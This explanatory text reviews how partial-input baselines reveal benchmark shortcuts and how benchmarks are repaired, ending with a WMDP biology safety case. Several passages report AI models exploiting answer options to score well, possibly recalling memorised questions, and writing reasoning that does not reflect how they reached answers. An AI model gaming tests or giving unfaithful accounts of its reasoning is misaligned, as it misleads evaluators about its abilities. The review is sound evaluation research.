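In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that a partial-input model or a simple word-based classifier had answered correctly, and rewrote the context by hand to change the label. One SNLI hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she walks an ox through a green field, so the label is contradiction. The new premise says that the ox carries her across the Sahara, which changes the label to entailment.

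They edited 600 contexts, half from SNLI and half from a related dataset about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion. For five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI, a RoBERTa model trained on the full SNLI examples gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases. For the sixth, from neutral to entailment, it did so in 42%. On the related dataset it scored 75% to 76%.

The six SNLI figures average 73%, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. If RoBERTa had mostly followed the cues, it would have done far worse, as the word-based classifier did (16%). So RoBERTa generally used the premise, but the cues probably still caused some errors. The 42% fits this explanation, because neutral hypotheses tend to contain extra details, and RoBERTa may have kept treating these details as a sign of neutrality even after the new premise confirmed them. However, there were only 50 examples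 of each kind, and edited premises may be harder in other ways. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong partial-input baseline is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, and that another test is needed to find out whether it is.

Rewriting premises by hand is slow. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar and colleagues (2023) used a faster method, replacing each premise with one from another example. A random premise will rarely entail or contradict the hypothesis, so the model should switch to "neutral". They therefore kept only the examples that the model did not call neutral at first, and counted how often its answer changed. Across ten datasets, they found that reliance on partial input depends mainly on the dataset. RoBERTa's good result on SNLI is therefore weak evidence about other benchmarks, and each one needs its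 own check. The swap is a weaker test than a hand-written edit, because a model can change its answer without understanding the new premise.

Gu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. For 40 medical questions, they replaced the image with one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues see this as a sign of brittle shortcuts, but a model that ignored the image would hardly ever have chosen the new answer, so both models must have used the image about half the time. They acknowledge that the new images may also have been harder to read.

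The clearest recent evidence comes from everyday advice. Asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away, many models say "walk", forgetting that the car has to be there. "Drive" is the right answer, but a model could also give it out of a general preference for the cautious option. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions. In one version a hidden constraint applies, and in the other a small edit removes it, for example by turning a couch that is too heavy to carry into a lamp. They define a model's selectivity as

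$$S = p_A - p_R,$$

where $p_A$ is how often the model chooses the option required by the constraint when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ is how often it chooses the same option after the edit. A model that always plays safe has a perfect $p_A$ and a selectivity of zero.

| Model | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
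| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best ordinary accuracy of the ten models tested, but came fourth when scored on both versions of each pair. All ten models applied the constraint where it was absent more often than they missed it where it was present, and this default toward caution inflated their ordinary accuracy. The human figures are somewhat inflated too, because the same ratings were used to decide which pairs to keep. Even the weakest model scored far above zero, however, so these models mostly do respond to the constraint.

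### From using a cue to lacking an ability

A model that uses a cue may still have the ability in question. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi et al., 2025) looks at this more directly using ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few colored grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The models had to state the rule as well as solve the puzzle.

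With the grids given as numbers, OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than people did (73%). But this accuracy overstated its grasp of the concepts, because about 27% of its correct answers came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. Some of the unintended rules used the numbers that stood for the colors, though these numbers were meant to be arbitrary. With the grids given as images, accuracy understated o3's grasp of the concepts, because the model solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%.

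The comparison with people is rough because the rule was missing or too unclear to classify for about 19% of people's correct answers. The model also may not have used the rule it stated, although Beger and colleagues found that rule and answer matched in over 90% of the cases they examined.

Another approach is to require the same rule to work repeatedly. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests more recent reasoning models, and the best model solved fewer than 24% of tasks when it had to get all ten test grids right. This standard is severe, because a model that solved each grid with a probability of 87%, independently of the others, would complete only about 25% of the tasks. A low score of this kind can come from occasional slips as well as from a missing concept.

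### When a model works out the missing question

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, raise a further difficulty. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a multiple-choice item whose options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that doesn't see the question might pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might guess that the question is about recycling and use its knowledge of what can be recycled. The paper regards only the first strategy as a serious flaw.

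The evidence for this view comes mainly from *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), which ran a choices-only test on 12 models and three benchmarks. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a set of school science questions (unrelated to ConceptARC). With four options, that corresponds to a solvable share of about 41%. The researchers then read the models' reasoning. When a model tried to guess the missing question, its guess matched the real one in 83% of the cases where it answered correctly and 9% of the cases where it answered wrongly. They conclude that partial-input success isn't always a flaw.

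One objection is that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) studied this with models trained on arithmetic problems of the form (a − b) × c. If c is zero, the answer is zero whatever a − b is. On problems with such a shortcut, the models relied more on skipping the intermediate step. Because these experiments were synthetic, they show a possible mechanism but not how often GPT-5 does the same.

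Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked the reasoning for faithfulness, and it passed. The gap between 83% and 9% also suggests that the guessed questions had something to do with the answers. But neither result shows where the guesses came from. A model that had seen the benchmark in training could recognize the options and recall the question, and its reasoning would look much the same. As a control, *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024), an earlier study by Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, had the model answer once with the question it guessed and once with a random question from the test set. Comparing the two can show whether the guess helps, but not whether it came from memory.

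The other objection is stronger. Even if the model reasons well, it is using information that users rarely provide. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without answer options. They measured how much the options help beyond lucky guessing:

$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

Here $A_{MC}$ is the accuracy with $k$ options and $A_{FT}$ is the accuracy when the model has to write its own answer. The bracket is the earlier guessing formula, with $A_{FT}$ as the solvable share. Nearly every model scored higher than the bracket predicts. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, though this figure includes lucky guesses. Part of the gap may also come from grading, since the program that graded the written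 answers could have rejected some correct ones. When models had to reason before seeing the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well they answered without options.

Answer options can also lower a score. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that removing the options substantially improved reasoning models' performance on puzzles about what one character believes another believes. With the options present, the models had tried to justify particular ones instead of working through the story.

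Balepur, Desai and Rudinger are therefore right that answering without the question doesn't show that a model reasons badly. But the benchmark is supposed to measure science knowledge, and if a model can earn points by reconstructing the question from the options, its score partly measures that skill instead.

### What to conclude and test next

| Result | Permitted conclusion | Next test |
|---|---|---|
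| Partial-input score well above chance | The visible part contains a cue to the answer | Change the hidden part so that a different answer is correct |
| Partial-input score near chance | This model found no useful cue in the visible part | Try a stronger or fine-tuned model, then look for cues that combine both parts |
| Full-input model keeps its old answer after the change | It relies on the cue for these questions | Test it on questions without the cue, or retrain it on counterexamples |
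| Full-input model gives the new correct answer | It uses the hidden part for these questions | Repeat with other datasets and other kinds of change |
| Reasoning model guesses the missing question correctly | The options reveal the question, or the model remembers it | Use newly written questions and withhold the options until the model has answered |

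## Repairing the benchmark and restating the claim

A benchmark that fails a partial-input test can still be useful. Its makers can delete, balance or rewrite the affected questions. Researchers can also grade the answers differently, or train models to rely less on the cue. Each remedy has helped in some cases and caused new problems in others, so a repaired benchmark needs testing again.

### Deleting the easy questions

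The simplest repair is to delete every question that a partial-input baseline gets right. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out, using the word "no" as an example, that this can replace one artifact with another. Suppose 100 hypotheses contain "no", of which 80 are contradictions, 10 are neutral and 10 are entailed. A classifier that answers "contradiction" whenever it sees the word gets 80 right. Deleting those 80 leaves 20 hypotheses, none of them contradictions. A new classifier can then use "no" to rule out contradiction and get half of the 20 right, compared with a third by chance. Gururangan and colleagues therefore prefer balancing cues across labels. They also suggest running a baseline while workers are still writing, to flag overused patterns.

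A filter also catches only the cues that its models can find. SWAG, a 2018 benchmark, asks a model to choose the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. SWAG generated wrong continuations by machine and kept those that fairly weak classifiers could not tell from the real one. Within months, BERT came close to human accuracy. That alone doesn't prove that BERT used a shortcut, since it was also a better language model. The evidence is clearer for SWAG's successor, HellaSwag, which used BERT itself as a filter. A classifier fine-tuned by Chandak and colleagues still got 87% on HellaSwag from the options alone.

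### B-Clean and its selection effect

Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter, B-Clean. Each model in a comparison first answers the whole benchmark without images. The researchers then delete every question that any model got right and test all the models on the remaining questions with images.

| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.1 (%) | Gemini-2.5-Pro (%) | Gemini-3-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
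| MicroVQA | 1,042 → 240 | 61.5 → 15.4 | 63.5 → 22.1 | 68.8 → 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 → 514 | 65.5 → 41.1 | 65.9 → 39.1 | 77.8 → 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 → 428 | 76.0 → 67.1 | 68.0 → 68.2 | 81.0 → 72.8 |

B-Clean would delete many questions even from a flawless benchmark, so the MicroVQA row doesn't necessarily show that GPT-5.1 can hardly read microscope images. With five options, a random guesser misses a question 80% of the time. Three independent guessers would all miss 0.8³, or 51%, of the questions, and B-Clean would delete the other 49%.

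Deleting questions at random would not lower any model's expected score, but B-Clean selects which questions to delete using the answers of the models being tested. Suppose a model reads the image correctly on half of the questions and otherwise repeats the guess it would make without the image. On a five-option benchmark with no shortcuts, it scores 60%, because it also guesses a fifth of the remaining questions correctly. B-Clean deletes every question on which the image-free guess was right, so the same model's score drops to 50%. A model that always repeated its image-free guess would score zero, compared with the 20% expected from fresh random guesses.

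This could explain how GPT-5.1 fell below chance. It answered 37 of 240 questions correctly (15.4%), while guessing would average 48. The shortfall is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could also be bad luck. Faulty questions may contribute too, because models tend to miss them with or without the image. If 5% of MicroVQA's original questions had a wrong answer key and nearly all of those faulty questions survived the filter, they would make up about a fifth of the remaining 240.

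The cleaned scores still have some value despite the selection. B-Clean deleted about three quarters of each benchmark, yet all three models scored at least 67% on the remaining MMMU-Pro questions, which none of them had answered correctly without the image. This is good evidence that they use the images there. The low MicroVQA scores are much weaker evidence that the models can't use microscope images.

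Asadi and colleagues also report that the ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places, but after cleaning they were only about ten questions apart on MedXpertQA-MM and five on MMMU-Pro, so the new order could easily be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning, since a different set of models would leave different questions.

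Using separate models for filtering and testing would reduce the selection effect. It would also help to delete a question only if a model answers it correctly in several runs without the image, with the options reshuffled each time. A random guesser would get a five-option question right three times in a row less than 1% of the time.

### Balancing the answers

The second version of the VQA dataset keeps the questions and pairs each one with two similar images that need different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer to both, so it can be right on at most one.

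Balancing doesn't remove every pattern that a model can learn from the questions alone. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used VQA-CP, which rearranges the balanced dataset so that the common answers differ between training and test. For questions beginning "What sport", the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A standard model scored 39.2%. When they trained it to rely less on the usual answer to each type of question, it scored 48.7%. The standard model had evidently still learned to rely on the usual answers, although the rearrangement may have made some of these patterns stronger than in the original data.

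### Training against the cue

The training method behind that improvement is a variant of product of experts. Researchers first train a deliberately limited model on the cue, such as a hypothesis-only classifier. Then they train the main model while multiplying its predictions by those of the limited model. If $p_c$ is the main model's probability for label $c$ and $b_c$ is the limited model's, the combined probability is

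$$\hat{p}_c = \frac{p_c\,b_c}{\sum_k p_k\,b_k}.$$

Suppose the limited model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each because the hypothesis contains "sleeping". If the main model gives all three labels equal probability, the combined prediction is also 0.8 for contradiction. When contradiction is the correct label, the error is small and training changes the main model little. When the correct label is entailment, its combined probability is only 0.1, and training pushes the main model to use evidence for entailment in the premise. At test time, researchers use the main model alone.

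Clark and colleagues used a word-overlap model as the limited model and tested BERT on HANS, the test set on which word overlap often gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4% to 67.9%, while accuracy on MultiNLI fell from 84.2% to 83.0%. A small loss on MultiNLI is expected because the cue does help there. A simpler method, which gives less weight to examples that the limited model already gets right, did slightly better on both, with 69.2% on HANS and 83.5% on MultiNLI. Results varied a lot between runs, so the difference between the methods may not mean much.

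Product of experts can also overcorrect. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues planted a code word that usually gave away the label and a second that indicated when the first was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel out the limited model in the unreliable cases, giving the label suggested by the first code word a probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given it about 33%. The variant they used on VQA-CP avoids this by letting the main model learn how far to trust the limited one on each example.

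These methods require researchers to know the cue in advance. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) avoids this by using a model that is weak in general as the limited model. On MultiNLI, the weak model learned the word-overlap rule without being designed to. The main model, trained against the weak model, improved on HANS but again did slightly worse on ordinary data.

There may be little left to gain from addressing hypothesis-only cues. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020) found that an ordinary BERT model scored only four points below the estimated upper bound on MultiNLI's hard subset.

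*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) compares a small model, ELECTRA, trained on SNLI with and without product-of-experts training. The correction lowered accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1% and agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%. Agreement should not fall to zero, since a perfect model would still agree with the hypothesis-only model whenever the latter was right. The paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as both 57.7% and 45.8%, but only the lower figure is compatible with the results. If the hypothesis-only model scored 57.7% and the corrected model 89.1% on the same test, both would be right on at least 46.8% of it, which is more than their reported agreement of 45.0%.

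If the 45.8% figure is correct, the corrected model agreed with the hypothesis-only model about as often as a perfect model would. But 45.8% is far below the 67% to 69% that hypothesis-only classifiers reached in 2018, so Mathew's classifier probably missed many of SNLI's cues. The method also differs from a true product of experts because it gives less weight to any example on which the hypothesis-only model is confident, even if that model is wrong. The examples it gets wrong are the counterexamples that would best teach the main model to ignore the cue.

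This kind of training changes the model but not the benchmark, so researchers still need a separate test, such as HANS, to see whether the training worked.

### Rewriting questions and grading free answers

Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker to find multiple-choice items that need repair. It uses language models to flag questions that appear online, questions with shortcuts in the options, and violations of 19 rules educators use for writing exams. To find shortcuts, it has three leading models choose an answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. It flags the item if the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. GPT-5 compares the two questions, and it agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

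On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, this reduced the share of suspect items to 6%, from the 83% that the models could answer without the question. The 6% may be too low, because BenchMarker also found 47% of TruthfulQA's items online, and the models may have remembered some questions instead of working them out.

Across 12 benchmarks, removing the items with shortcuts did not change the ranking of ten models. Removing items that broke at least two writing rules moved some models by up to two places, more than removing the same number of items at random did. Fixing the wording may therefore matter more for a leaderboard than removing shortcuts, at least under BenchMarker's narrow definition of a shortcut.

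Earlier repairs often introduced new faults. When MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by a language model, the share of items with an implausible option rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer from 10% to 22%. In one item, the right answer is "zero" and a supposedly wrong option is "does not change", which means the same thing. Balepur and colleagues also asked three language models to correct the flaws that BenchMarker had found in TruthfulQA. The share of items breaking at least two rules fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new error.

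Chandak and colleagues suggest removing the options altogether. In answer matching, a model sees only the question and writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether this means the same as a reference answer. They measured how well this and other grading methods agree with correct grading, using Scott's π:

$$\pi = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On hard mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, ordinary multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because models chose the right option for problems they could not solve unaided. Answer matching with a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, reached 0.97. A far larger model, DeepSeek-V3, reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 with one.

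They also compared the methods with human graders on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The best of the matching models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Model rankings changed noticeably. For example, R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma-3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA-Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points and the best model in the comparison got 60%, so models still had room to improve on a benchmark that had looked nearly solved. Grading this way cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote shorter responses when they weren't given options.

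Many multiple-choice questions, however, don't work without their options. Chandak and colleagues discarded more than half of the questions because they were too vague or had several correct answers, and the rest leaned toward science and mathematics. They did not test whether a model could fool the grader by giving vague or multiple answers. Answer matching also does not remove cues in the question itself, as with VSI-Bench's predictable counting questions.

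### A safety case: the WMDP biology questions

Shortcuts can also distort evidence about whether a safeguard works. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from training data keeps a model from learning that biology. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 four-option questions about biology that is related to dangerous knowledge but is not itself dangerous.

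Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on this test. Three language models that saw only the options scored between 50% and 55%. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions that all three models got right, which were 31.8% of the test. Unlike B-Clean, this rule removes few questions that were answered correctly by luck, since three random guessers would all be right on only 1.6% of the questions.

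| Training data | All 1,273 questions (%) | The 405 removed (%) | The 868 kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weak filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

On the repaired benchmark, both filtered models still score below the unfiltered one, so the main conclusion holds. But the strong filter's effect shrinks from 12.9 points to 8.5, and its small advantage over the weak filter disappears. The shortcuts had also inflated the filtered models' scores. Before and after the repair, each filter removed roughly half of the unfiltered model's margin above the 25% expected from guessing.

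The repair was probably incomplete. The published scores imply that the three language models could still answer 27% to 34% of the remaining questions correctly from the options alone. This is close to chance, but deleting questions they had answered correctly was bound to lower their scores. A model fine-tuned on the options might find more cues, as happened with HellaSwag.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore ran a second test, on 1,076 questions, without showing the model the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer as a continuation of the question and took the most probable one as its choice. The filtered models scored at about chance level, which strengthens the conclusion. Chandak and colleagues found that this kind of scoring agreed very poorly with correct grading on mathematics problems (a π of 0.07), possibly because the model cannot reason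 before answering. This limitation matters less for factual questions and for models that have not learned to reason at length.

Another possible explanation was that the filters had removed practice with multiple-choice questions as well as biology. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both gained about two points on the 868 questions, so the gap between them stayed about the same.

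### How to report the result

Asadi and colleagues recommend that image benchmarks routinely report the difference between scores with and without images. The reader also needs the chance level, the score after any repair and a claim no broader than these figures support. Their results for GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro could be reported like this:

GPT-5.1 answered 76.0% of 1,730 four-option questions correctly with the images and 47.9% without them. Random guessing would give 25%. With the images, GPT-5.1 scored 67.1% on the 428 questions that it, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro all failed to answer correctly without them. These results show that GPT-5.1 uses images to answer many college-level questions, but not that it needed or understood the image in 76% of cases. The 67.1% can be compared only with the other two models' scores on the same 428 questions.

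The MicroVQA results support the narrower claim that images raised GPT-5.1's score by about 18 points. The 240 remaining questions are too few and too heavily selected to show how well the model reads microscope images.
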